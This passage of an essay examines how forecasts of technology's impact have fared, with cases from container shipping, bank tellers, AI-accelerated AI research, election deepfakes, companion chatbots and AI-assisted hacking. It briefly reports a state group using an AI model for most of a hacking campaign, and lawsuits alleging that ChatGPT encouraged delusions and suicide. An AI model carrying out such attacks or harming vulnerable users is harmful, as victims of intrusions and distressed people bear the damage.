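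Cheap and predictable shipping let companies reorganise production across countries. Levinson gives the example of the Barbie doll, which workers in China assembled from Taiwanese plastic, Japanese nylon hair and American pigments. New York's clothing makers, whom Chinitz had thought safe, had to compete with factories in Asia. The 1960s studies allowed for adoption of the container but assumed trade would follow its old trend, which set the multiplier to 1.

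These effects took decades. Ports had to install cranes and find land for stacking boxes, and the industry had to agree on standard sizes. American regulators controlled much of what railways and truckers could charge until Congress loosened the rules in 1980. Tariffs also fell and communications improved over the same period, so nobody can credit the container with all of the growth in trade. But a planner who corrected the 1960s studies only for slow ports and strict regulators would have lowered a long-run forecast that was already too low.

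### Cash machines and bank tellers

American banks began to install cash machines around 1970, automating one of bank tellers' most common tasks. The economist James Bessen found that an average urban branch had about 20 tellers in 1988 and about 13 in 2004. But having fewer tellers made a branch cheaper to run, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. Urban branches therefore needed about 93 percent as many tellers in 2004 as in 1988 (13/20 × 1.43 = 0.93), whereas a forecast based only on counting automated tasks would have been that most tellers would lose their jobs.

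The United States had about 500,000 tellers in 1980 and about 550,000 in 2010. Their work shifted from counting cash towards selling loans and credit cards. Cash machines were only one reason banks opened more branches. States and Congress had also relaxed the laws on where banks could open them.

By 2024 the number of tellers had fallen to about 350,000, although many people had cited the story as proof that automation does not destroy jobs. Among American households with bank accounts, the share that mainly used a phone to manage them rose from about 6 percent in 2013 to nearly half in 2023, according to surveys by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Customers who can pay bills and deposit cheques with a phone have little reason to visit a branch, and banks closed thousands of branches. The financial crisis, mergers and years of low interest rates also gave banks reasons to close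 branches, so smartphones probably explain only part of the fall in teller numbers.

Forecasts of teller jobs based on the cash machine alone would have been wrong twice. In 1975 such a forecast would have predicted that the jobs would disappear, but for 35 years they did not, because banks opened more branches. In 2010 the machine's record would have suggested that tellers were safe, just before their numbers fell by more than a third. The number of branches depended on people having a reason to visit them, and better data about cash machines would not have shown that this reason was about to weaken.

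### AI that speeds up AI research

The best argument that people underestimate AI's impact is that AI can help produce its own follow-on inventions. The laser's use in telecommunications depended on other people improving glass fibre. AI models already write code and run experiments for the companies that build them, so each generation may speed up the development of the next. A forecast that holds the gain per use fixed omits this feedback, and Jones and Tonetti's simulations include it only as part of research in general.

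In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI tried to measure how much coding agents, which carry out long programming tasks by themselves, speed up its work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46 percent of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

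The rise could overstate or understate the models' improvement by an unknown amount, because researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over. Completing assigned tasks is also different from having good ideas. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' judgement. When asked about certain ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said agents had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

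METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it found that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that help from AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. On those figures, AI's help makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), and ten years of progress at the old pace would take about six.

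That number is uncertain. The estimated total acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The findings are good evidence that AI already speeds up AI development, but not of how much.

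### Mathematics as a preview

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) explains why he now expects advanced AI sooner. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

Progress in mathematics did much to persuade him. In 2023 AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2026 a model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million-dollar prize. In October OpenAI released hundreds of further results by an internal model, many with proofs that a computer can check. The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, and revised 14 others.

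The philosopher Toby Ord objects that current systems prove things but have shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or find new fields. Patel replies that these systems solved a famous problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the ideas it adds, while an AI company wants any recipe that makes a model better or cheaper to train. A system that keeps trying many combinations of known ideas could therefore be very useful to such a company. Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years before they did.

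The comparison is weaker on testing. A computer can check a formal proof quickly and cheaply, but the final test of a new training method is to train a large model with it, which takes scarce chips and a lot of time. Small trials help, but they don't always predict results at full scale. Even with unlimited good ideas, the supply of chips would limit how many could be fully tested.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discussed a "software-only singularity", a loop in which better AIs use a fixed pool of chips and data so much more efficiently that, for example, ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to give this more than a 10 to 20 percent chance in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full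 automation is 2040, though he expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by 2027.

The gap between Erdil and Kokotajlo matters less for an impact forecast than it seems. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI would add 5 percent to output by 2035 without the loop and 50 percent with it. The probability-weighted average is between 9.5 and 14 percent at Erdil's odds of the loop, and 27.5 percent if the odds are 50 percent. A forecaster who ignores the loop predicts 5 percent, which is the most likely outcome at Erdil's odds but only about a third to a half of the average at those odds.

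More research output need not mean more usable knowledge. In *The End of Mathematics*, the mathematician Litt (2026) imagines a future in which AI becomes superhuman at mathematics but mathematical progress stalls. Litt presents this as a story about existing trends, not a prediction. The corrections to OpenAI's manuscripts are a small example of the checking that follows a burst of results.

### AI that installs itself

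Faster research raises the gain per use, but it does not directly help the many firms that hardly use the models they have. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, concedes that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity at work. But AI might also raise the share of firms that adopt it and the share of the potential gain they realise, by doing some of the work of installing it.

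No earlier general-purpose technology could do much of this; an electric motor, for example, could not redraw a factory's floor plan. An AI agent can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, clean up those records and answer the staff's questions about the new system. The Rundown AI describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. Most firms have far less expert help than Anthropic, so the example is less typical, but they also have more to gain.

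The work that agents can't speed up again limits how quickly companies can adopt AI. Suppose a company needs 24 months to put AI into its main work, with 14 for software, data and testing and 10 for decisions, approvals and getting people to change their habits. If agents make the technical work ten times faster, the total falls to 11.4 months. It can't fall below 10 months, however good the agents become. A forecaster who assumed the old lag would overestimate the time by more than a factor of two, while one who assumed instant adoption would be almost a year too early, even for a firm that started at once.

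There is little evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own adoption across the economy, because surveys show most firms using it only lightly. But OpenAI's success rates at least doubled between March and October, so surveys from early in the year cover firms that had much weaker agents. If AI does speed up its own adoption, firms that started using it in late 2026 should take much less time to reach daily use across the company than firms that started in 2023.

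## Social effects: harms predicted and harms missed

The four factors that link a capability to a rise in output suit social effects badly. They start from a gain and can only shrink or enlarge it, whereas a chatbot that works exactly as its designers intended can still leave a lonely person worse off. To forecast a harm, someone has to ask who wants to use the tool and for what, how many people it reaches, how those people respond, and what defences stand in the way. As a rough product:

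harm = number of uses × people reached per use × effect on each person × share that defences miss

A demonstration of a convincing fake video establishes that the first term can be above zero. It gives no value for the other three.

In 1980 David Collingridge, of the University of Aston in England, explained why societies tend to learn those values late. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but cannot yet foresee what it will do. By the time its effects are clear, companies, habits and laws have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's dilemma is a reason to warn early, on thin evidence. Some of those warnings will be about harms that never arrive, and they may draw attention away from harms that do.

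### The 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called false information the most severe short-term risk facing the world and blamed AI for amplifying it. Later that month, New Hampshire voters received a call in a clone of President Biden's voice asking them not to vote in the primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1. Nobody repeated the call, which is partly why it stood out.

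The most detailed count came after the American election, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. Kapoor and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan examined every case in WIRED magazine's list of political AI use in elections around the world. Half of them, 39, involved no attempt to deceive. Of the 22 cases in which candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning, 19 seemed meant to improve the material, and one Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a cloned voice to speak to voters. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that each of the 39 deceptive fakes could have been made without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars.

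They were judging their own forecast, since both had predicted that AI would not cause a flood of political falsehoods. But other tallies agree with theirs. The News Literacy Project found that cheap fakes, such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut footage, were seven times as common as AI-made content in false claims about the American election. The ratio was more than 20 to 1 in Bangladesh. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) used a different database and also found that deceptive fakes were only a fraction of the total. The Alan Turing Institute found almost no evidence that AI had affected that year's European elections, according to VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election*.

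These lists contain only the fakes that somebody noticed, so they would miss any that passed as real. The Social Science Research Council carries a summary stating that AI did not affect the outcome of American elections, but a count of incidents cannot establish that. However, the forecast was that societies would be destabilised, and people would have noticed that without a database.

Simon and Altay, in *Generative AI and elections*, explain why the forecast was wrong. For false content to sway voters, someone has to make it, voters have to see it, and it has to change their minds. AI made the content easier to produce. But attention is scarce, and most people get their political news from a few sources they already trust. A grainy phone video that the BBC has checked persuades more people than a flawless one from a stranger, because the BBC has a reputation that AI can't give the stranger.

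People who consume political falsehoods mostly seek them out because the stories fit what they already believe, and the internet could meet that demand before AI. In the weeks before the American election, two of the most prominent false stories were that immigrants were eating pets and that the government was mishandling hurricane relief. The security researcher Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI did not drive the spread of either.

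Another possible explanation is that the warnings worked. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant behind the Biden call $6 million, which might well put off imitators, and Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering election questions. If a forecast of harm leads people to prevent the harm, the record looks the same as if the forecast had been wrong from the start. The cheap fakes are evidence against this being the main explanation, because many people went on deceiving voters, mostly without AI.

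### The 2026 midterms

AI-generated political ads arrived in volume two years later. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that this total was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure of about $62,000, and that 90 percent of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. The multiple is so large mostly because the 2024 figure was so small. AdImpact, which tracks political advertising, had projected $10.8 billion of spending on all political ads in the cycle, so the identified AI ads would account for under 2 percent.

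That share is probably too low. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports that researchers had found 33 AI-made ads by May and at least 164 by early September. They followed news reports, searched for ads with an AI disclaimer and watched for visible signs of AI. These methods catch deepfakes and labelled ads but miss subtle, unlabelled ones. Federal law and many states require no label, as the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* notes.

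In a later count, more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos had no disclosure (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). If that count used the same methods, the true share is probably higher, because a search for disclaimers misses ads without them.

There is little sign that the ads moved votes. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, notes that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won the Senate race in Texas. One victory is weak evidence that the ads failed, and so is the Republicans' poor result overall. Republicans ran most of the AI ads, but many other things were going against them that year, and nobody knows how they would have done without the ads. Measuring the effect would take an experiment that showed the ads to some voters and not to similar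 ones.

Before 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that AI lowers the cost of producing falsehoods but not of distributing them. In the 2026 midterms, campaigns paid for distribution and opinion still did not visibly shift, which suggests that persuading people is at least as hard as reaching them. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates that AI campaign videos appeal mainly to influencers who already support the candidate. If so, the videos could bring in money and followers but not votes.

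A conversation with an AI model may persuade voters better than an ad. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had Americans chat with a model that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. The model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the measured effect of video ads in earlier elections. But the researchers had recruited people to talk to the model. A campaign would first have to get its opponents' supporters to talk to one, and the 2026 spending on ads did not test whether it could.

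Deepfakes may also do harm even when nobody believes them. The legal scholar Nathaniel Persily told Axios (*Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, 2026) that the larger worry is politicians dismissing real footage as fake. They can do this without any convincing fakes, as long as the public knows that deepfakes exist, so counting deepfakes would not measure this harm.

### Emotional reliance on chatbots

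While public attention was on elections, people were forming attachments to chatbots, a possibility that was already known. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the very simple chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, was disturbed by how quickly people confided in it. *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, a 2022 paper from DeepMind (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues), listed 21 risks, including that people would treat conversational systems as human and rely on them too much. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing the danger to children and emotionally fragile people.

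Early warnings about people's attachment to chatbots carried little weight. The open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models covered propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control, but did not mention attachment. That same month, OpenAI published a risk assessment of its model GPT-4 with a section on overreliance, meaning users trusting wrong answers. Its August 2024 assessment of GPT-4o included a separate section on emotional reliance, after the company noticed testers talking to the model as if they had a bond with it.

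Experts and companies underestimated AI companionship only in the sense that they ranked the problem low, since nobody published a number that later data could refute. In spring 2025, Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, surveyed about 1,000 teenagers and found that 72 percent had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT found that only 1.9 percent of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, but that is about 340 million of the 18 billion messages sent each week.

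A forecaster in 2022 could also have judged the risk to each user correctly and still missed the scale of these harms by underestimating adoption. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed heightened emotional attachment to it, and that 0.15 percent showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million users, so each group had about 1.2 million people, compared with 1,500 if it had had a million users.

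None of this shows that the chatbots caused the distress. About 5 percent of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many suicidal users. In a trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks and were randomly assigned a type of conversation and either text or voice. Those who used it most were lonelier, depended on it more and socialized less with other people. But participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. Other experiments have found that a companion chatbot relieves loneliness, at least for a week or so. Average effects in either direction seem small, and trials of this size are far too small to detect rare, severe harms.

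The lawsuits concern the rare disasters. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. By late 2026 OpenAI faced more than a dozen private suits. Eight state attorneys general sued it on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide, and that the company presented it as safe when it was not. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users. These are allegations, and chat transcripts may not show what the users would have done without the chatbot.

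Character.AI declared bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) links the company to lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used its product. In December a buyer won the platform at auction for a little over $32 million. The collapse is good evidence that companion chatbots carry a legal and commercial risk that investors had overlooked, but poor evidence of how much harm the product did, because a company can fail over legal costs, lost customers or competition from general-purpose chatbots. Character.AI and Google had agreed in January 2026 to settle several of the families' cases, so those ended without a verdict on cause.

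Collingridge's dilemma fits this case closely. A company can technically change a chatbot overnight for everyone, which no car maker can do with cars already on the road, but users resist. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, so many people protested that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. Early assessments had ranked attachment low among the likely effects, but it had become one of the obstacles to changing the product. As with sociable calls on the early telephone, customers' wishes mattered more than the makers' intentions.

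### Cyberattacks

Early assessments found little AI-assisted hacking. In 2023, OpenAI's testers judged that GPT-4 did not improve on existing tools for breaking into computer systems. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that five state-linked groups had used OpenAI's models, mostly for background research, translation and fixing code. The two companies had seen nothing especially new in how the groups used them.

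Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made a more accurate forecast in January 2024, when it judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, mainly by improving methods that hackers already used. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude against about 30 organisations, and that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The 2024 forecast was right about the direction, but the sharp increase came about eight months after the forecast period ended. Smaller increases may have come sooner.

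The phrase "marked rise" is imprecise, but figures from Japan are consistent with it. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, roughly eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Investigators think many of the breaches involved AI, but no one has published the share.

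According to the NCSC, the attacks were not new. Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones, which made their work faster, cheaper and more persistent. Someone who asked in 2024 whether AI could do anything a skilled hacker could not would have answered no, perhaps correctly, and concluded that little would change. As an invented example, suppose that one attempt in a thousand succeeds. If each attempt takes $500 of a skilled person's time, a break-in costs $500,000, and only rich targets are worth attacking. If an agent makes each attempt for $1, a break-in costs $1,000, and a village dentist is worth attacking. A fall in cost can therefore greatly increase the number of attacks without any new technique.

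The same reasoning gave the wrong answer for elections, because a deceptive video cost at most a few hundred dollars before AI, and making one was never the hard part. Hacking is different because skilled labour is a large part of its cost. To judge whether cheaper AI will enlarge a harm, a forecaster should therefore find out what the people causing it currently spend their money and time on.

### When one failure is enough

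Jones gives a general reason to expect harms sooner than benefits. Weak links delay AI's benefits, but harm can come from breaking a single link. In his example, a malicious person might use a model with superhuman skill at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory before the rest of the economy has benefited.

If a benefit depends on ten steps that each independently work 90 percent of the time, the chance that all ten work is about 35 percent (0.9^10). A harm that needs only one of those steps to fail has about a 65 percent chance of happening. Attackers also skip much of what slows down everyone else, since a criminal does not wait for a regulator's approval, retrain staff or ask an insurer.

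The 2024 election forecasts do not fit this pattern, because deceiving one voter does not change a result. A falsehood has to reach many people who would otherwise have voted differently, persuade them and survive correction, and opposing falsehoods must not cancel it out. All of these conditions must hold, so this harm is delayed for the same reason that benefits are.

Hacking fits Jones's argument only in part. A network has many weak points and an intruder needs only one, but careful organisations layer their defences. If three independent layers each fail 10 percent of the time, all three fail together once in a thousand attempts. The NCSC said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, which suggests that most victims lacked those layers. Chatbot harms follow neither pattern, because they happen to one person at a time without any shared system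 having to fail, and they add up with the number of users.

Very close elections are an exception. In 2000, a margin of 537 votes out of nearly six million in Florida decided the American presidency, and an effect too small for any poll to detect could have reversed that result. A forecaster worried about such a case should estimate how likely a decisive race is to be that close and how likely fakes are to push it one way. That would be a much narrower claim than the one the World Economic Forum made in 2024.

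## How past forecasts scored, and in which direction they missed

Most old forecasts that people still talk about either went badly wrong or came strikingly true. Such cases can show how a forecast fails, but not how often forecasts fail or whether they usually run too high or too low. Finding that out requires choosing forecasts without regard to how they turned out and scoring them all by the same rule.

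### Famous failures and self-awarded marks

Caslon Analytics, in *forecasting*, collects dozens of predictions that now look ridiculous, but cautions that some of the best known are not genuine. IBM, for example, disputes the story that Thomas Watson saw a market for only five computers. The company says the number comes from its 1953 annual meeting, where Watson's son said IBM had shown the plans for a new machine to about 20 firms, expecting five orders, and had received 18.

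Quartz concludes from a similar list that experts tend to get the direction of change right but its pace, main uses and social consequences wrong. A list that leaves out successful forecasts would give the same impression even if experts usually got all of these right.

Scoring mostly well-regarded forecasters can make past forecasts look more accurate than they were. About 80 percent of the predictions in H. G. Wells's 1901 book *Anticipations* were at least partly right, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*, but hardly anyone scores forgotten books from the same year.

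Scores also depend on who grades the forecasts. Admirers of Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86 percent accuracy, counting 115 of his 147 predictions as correct and 12 more as nearly correct. The blogger Dan Luu went through the list behind that claim and found 7 percent correct. A futurist reports on his blog, Hinesight, that he and his colleagues were about 67 percent accurate.

Luu took predictors from Wikipedia's list of futurists to avoid choosing people by reputation, and all of them had poor records. The better predictors in the same post knew their fields deeply, but Luu picked them from memory as people with decent records, so they are weak evidence that deep knowledge makes a good forecaster.

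### Scoring whole samples

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions from those years with what later happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about technical change, which is close to a direct comparison of impact forecasts with capability forecasts. General technical knowledge was at best weakly related to accuracy, and specialists were no more accurate in their own fields than others were.

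In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts judge the list. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, they independently rated each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking), and a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

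About 45 percent of the forecasts passed. Direct satellite broadcasts to homes and widespread business use of computers were among the best rated, and human hibernation was among the worst. The rule was fairly lenient, because a forecast still passed if four judges gave it a 1 and the other four gave it a 3, meaning "not yet".

As Muehlhauser points out, it is hard to say whether 45 percent is good, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations were. But Kahn and Wiener clearly expected more. They also listed 25 less likely innovations, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". The top of that range is odds of five to one, or 83 percent, so they must have thought each of the 100 had a better than 83 percent chance, which makes them very overconfident.

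Albright found that about 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with fewer than about half in each other field. His explanation is that computing was already getting steadily cheaper and more capable by 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. He proposed this after seeing the scores, but other samples show a similar pattern.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a sample of past forecasts. The project began with 310 forecasts that the researchers could check, and a 2012 extension raised the number to 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast period before or after the predicted date. For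 example, an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003.

Fye and colleagues found that about 38 percent of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of longer-range ones did. Of the nine features they examined, only the forecasting method and how far ahead the forecast looked had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts based on numerical data were best at predicting when an event would happen, while panels of experts named the most events that eventually happened.

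*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same rule to 423 forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, taken from 16 documents by organisations such as the United Nations and NASA. About 36 percent succeeded, compared with the 21 percent Mullins estimated for random guessing. Technology forecasts succeeded 37 percent of the time and economic forecasts 18 percent.

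That gap fits Wise's finding that effects are harder to predict. But most of the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises, which did worse than trend analysis on other subjects too. The report's claim that every method beat random guessing is too strong, because the test checked only whether any method did significantly worse than guessing, and the expert panels scored 17 percent.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a much higher score. Kott and Perconti collected 81 statements about the technology of 2020 from five publications of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged how far each had come true, and the average was 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. Statements about information technologies averaged 0.87, and those about physical technologies, such as weapons and vehicles, averaged 0.65.

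Much of the difference between 76 and 14 percent could come from the scoring rules. If someone predicted in 1990 that a weapon would exist in 2020, and it appeared in 1998, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as right because the weapon existed by 2020. Under the 30 percent rule, the forecast would be wrong because the weapon had to appear between 2011 and 2029.

Kott and Perconti also scored only whether a technology was ready in any developed country. They deliberately ignored whether armies had adopted it, because adoption depends on wars and politics. They found readiness much easier to judge objectively than impact. Their result is therefore good evidence that people can make useful capability forecasts decades ahead, but it is almost no evidence of how well they can forecast impact.

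### Who was right about the telephone

Ithiel de Sola Pool and his colleagues studied forecasts, made between 1876 and the Second World War, of how the telephone would affect society. They asked which forecasts had proved right, which had gone wrong and why. They judged the forecasts with hindsight and had no panel of independent raters.

Alexander Graham Bell made a good forecast in an 1878 letter to investors. He described wires running from homes, shops and factories to a central office that could connect any of them, at a time when most telephones linked two fixed points. One bad forecast was that the telephone would defeat crime. It came from journalists and reformers, not from the telephone's developers or experts on policing.

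Pool concluded that the best forecasters had considered both what the equipment could do and whether a service would be profitable. This supports the idea that attention to context improves forecasts. It need not conflict with Wise's result, because someone can know how a machine works without knowing who will buy it.

But Bell and his partners were building the business, so unlike a journalist writing about crime, they could help their forecasts come true. Pool's team also found few serious forecasts of the telephone's social effects by historians or social scientists, so there was little to compare the good forecasts with.

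### Too early or too late

Fye and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated the time until an event about as often as they underestimated it, and Mullins found the same for long-range forecasts. These results suggest no general tendency to be too optimistic or too pessimistic, but Mullins could calculate an error in the date only for events that happened, and 187 of the 423 forecast events had not. The comparison therefore leaves out forecasts of technologies that never arrived, which are extreme cases of optimism. Some of the 187 concerned other subjects, such as population, so not all of them show optimism about technology.

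Mullins scored 58 forecasts by expert panels, almost all from a survey that RAND published in 1964. Nineteen of the predicted events happened, on average about six years earlier than the experts had expected. The other 39 did not happen. The experts were too cautious about the timing of the events that happened, but far too optimistic about how many would happen. Vague wording may explain why some events seemed to come early. For instance, the panel predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942.

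The samples also leave out some underestimates. Kott and Perconti point out that studies like theirs score only what forecasters predicted, so they miss technologies that nobody foresaw. Without knowing how many such technologies there were, nobody can use these studies to say whether forecasters expect too much or too little of technology overall.

Amara's law is the narrower claim that people overestimate a technology's short-run effects and underestimate its long-run ones. The overall balance that Fye and colleagues found between forecasts that were too early and too late does not refute it, because early errors in short-range forecasts could have offset late errors in long-range ones.

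Mullins plotted the errors against the length of the forecast and found no trend. That is some evidence against Amara's law, because the forecasts ran from 10 to 36 years, on both sides of the fifteen years at which Ridley expects forecasts to be about right. But the plot covers only events that happened, and it shows errors in timing, while Amara's law is about the size of a technology's effects. A technology can arrive when predicted and still have much larger effects than expected.

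### Thirty years of productivity forecasts

Forecasts of economic growth do estimate size. Since the early 1990s, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters has asked economists to forecast productivity growth (output per hour of work, not TFP) over the next ten years. The economist N. Kundan Kishor compared these forecasts with actual growth in *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026). The table gives yearly growth rates.

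| Date of forecast | Forecast for the next ten years | Growth that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 to 1998 | 1.5% | 2.1 to 2.7% |
| 2004 | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| 2023 | 1.3% | Not yet known |
| Early 2026 | 1.8% | Not yet known |

The survey first greatly underestimated growth in output per hour, then overestimated it. Its earlier forecast of 1.5 percent a year implied a rise of 16 percent over ten years, but actual growth of 2.1 to 2.7 percent a year raised output per hour by 23 to 31 percent. Its 2004 forecast implied a ten-year rise of 28 percent, twice the actual rise of 14 percent.

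Much of the underestimate of productivity growth in the 1990s came from poor data. In February 1997 official statistics put it at only 0.7 percent a year over the previous ten years, so a forecast of 1.5 percent looked optimistic. Statisticians first estimated growth in 1996 at 0.8 percent, then raised the figure to 2.7 percent after correcting the data on hours worked and starting to count software as investment. Until they counted software, the statistics left out some of the kind of investment that the J-curve describes.

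The revision to 1996 raised that year's growth by 1.9 points, which raises the ten-year average by 0.19 points. If the forecasters had raised their forecast by the same amount, it would have been about 1.7 percent, and the error would have been roughly a sixth to a third smaller. Revisions to other years could have reduced it further.

The Congressional Budget Office had to rely on the same statistics. It raised its ten-year projection from 1.15 percent in 1997 to 2.7 percent in 2001. By then it had better data, but it had also seen several more years of fast growth, so the increase can't be attributed to the revisions alone. The survey's forecasters were also slow to adjust. They did not raise their forecast until about 2000, although productivity growth had begun to pick up around 1995.

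That excuse does not apply to the 2004 overestimate. Forecasters had raised their expectations just as the boom was ending. The 2008 financial crisis then reduced growth further, and a forecast based on technology was unlikely to include it.

Kishor attributes both errors to forecasters following the recent past closely and missing turning points. They lowered their forecast to 1.3 percent in February 2023, the first survey after ChatGPT appeared, and began to raise it only a year later. If Kishor is right, the survey is a poor example of context neglect, because these forecasters seem to have reasoned mainly from past growth and not from the technology.

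The record can't be used to test Amara's law either. Every forecast covers ten years, so short-term forecasts can't be compared with long-term ones, and growth depends on much more than one technology. The record also contains little independent evidence. The forecasts from 1992 to 1998 never changed and cover overlapping decades, so their misses amount to little more than a single error.

### Missing context as an explanation after the fact

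Missing context can explain almost any error once the outcome is known. One critic of the 1.5 percent forecast could say that the forecasters left out amplifying context, namely the internet and the firms that were finally reorganising around computers. Another could say that they gave too much weight to damping context, because years of disappointing returns from computers had taught them to expect delays. Both explanations fit the outcome, but the first implies that the forecasters should have considered more context, and the second that they should have given less weight to the context they had.

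If growth had instead fallen to 0.8 percent, the critics could have said that the forecasters ignored how long firms take to reorganise. The actual outcome doesn't support an explanation that critics could have given for any outcome.

The four-factor product has the same weakness. If an effect turns out half as large as forecast, perhaps half of the potential users adopted the technology and realised the full gain, or everyone adopted it and realised half, or a quarter adopted it and new uses doubled the effect. Some combination of values for the factors will fit any result, so the product explains an error only if someone measures the factors separately.

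RAND's forecast about electronic health records is a better case because Kellermann and Jones could check each of its written assumptions. But they could not show that the forecast savings would have occurred if those assumptions had held.

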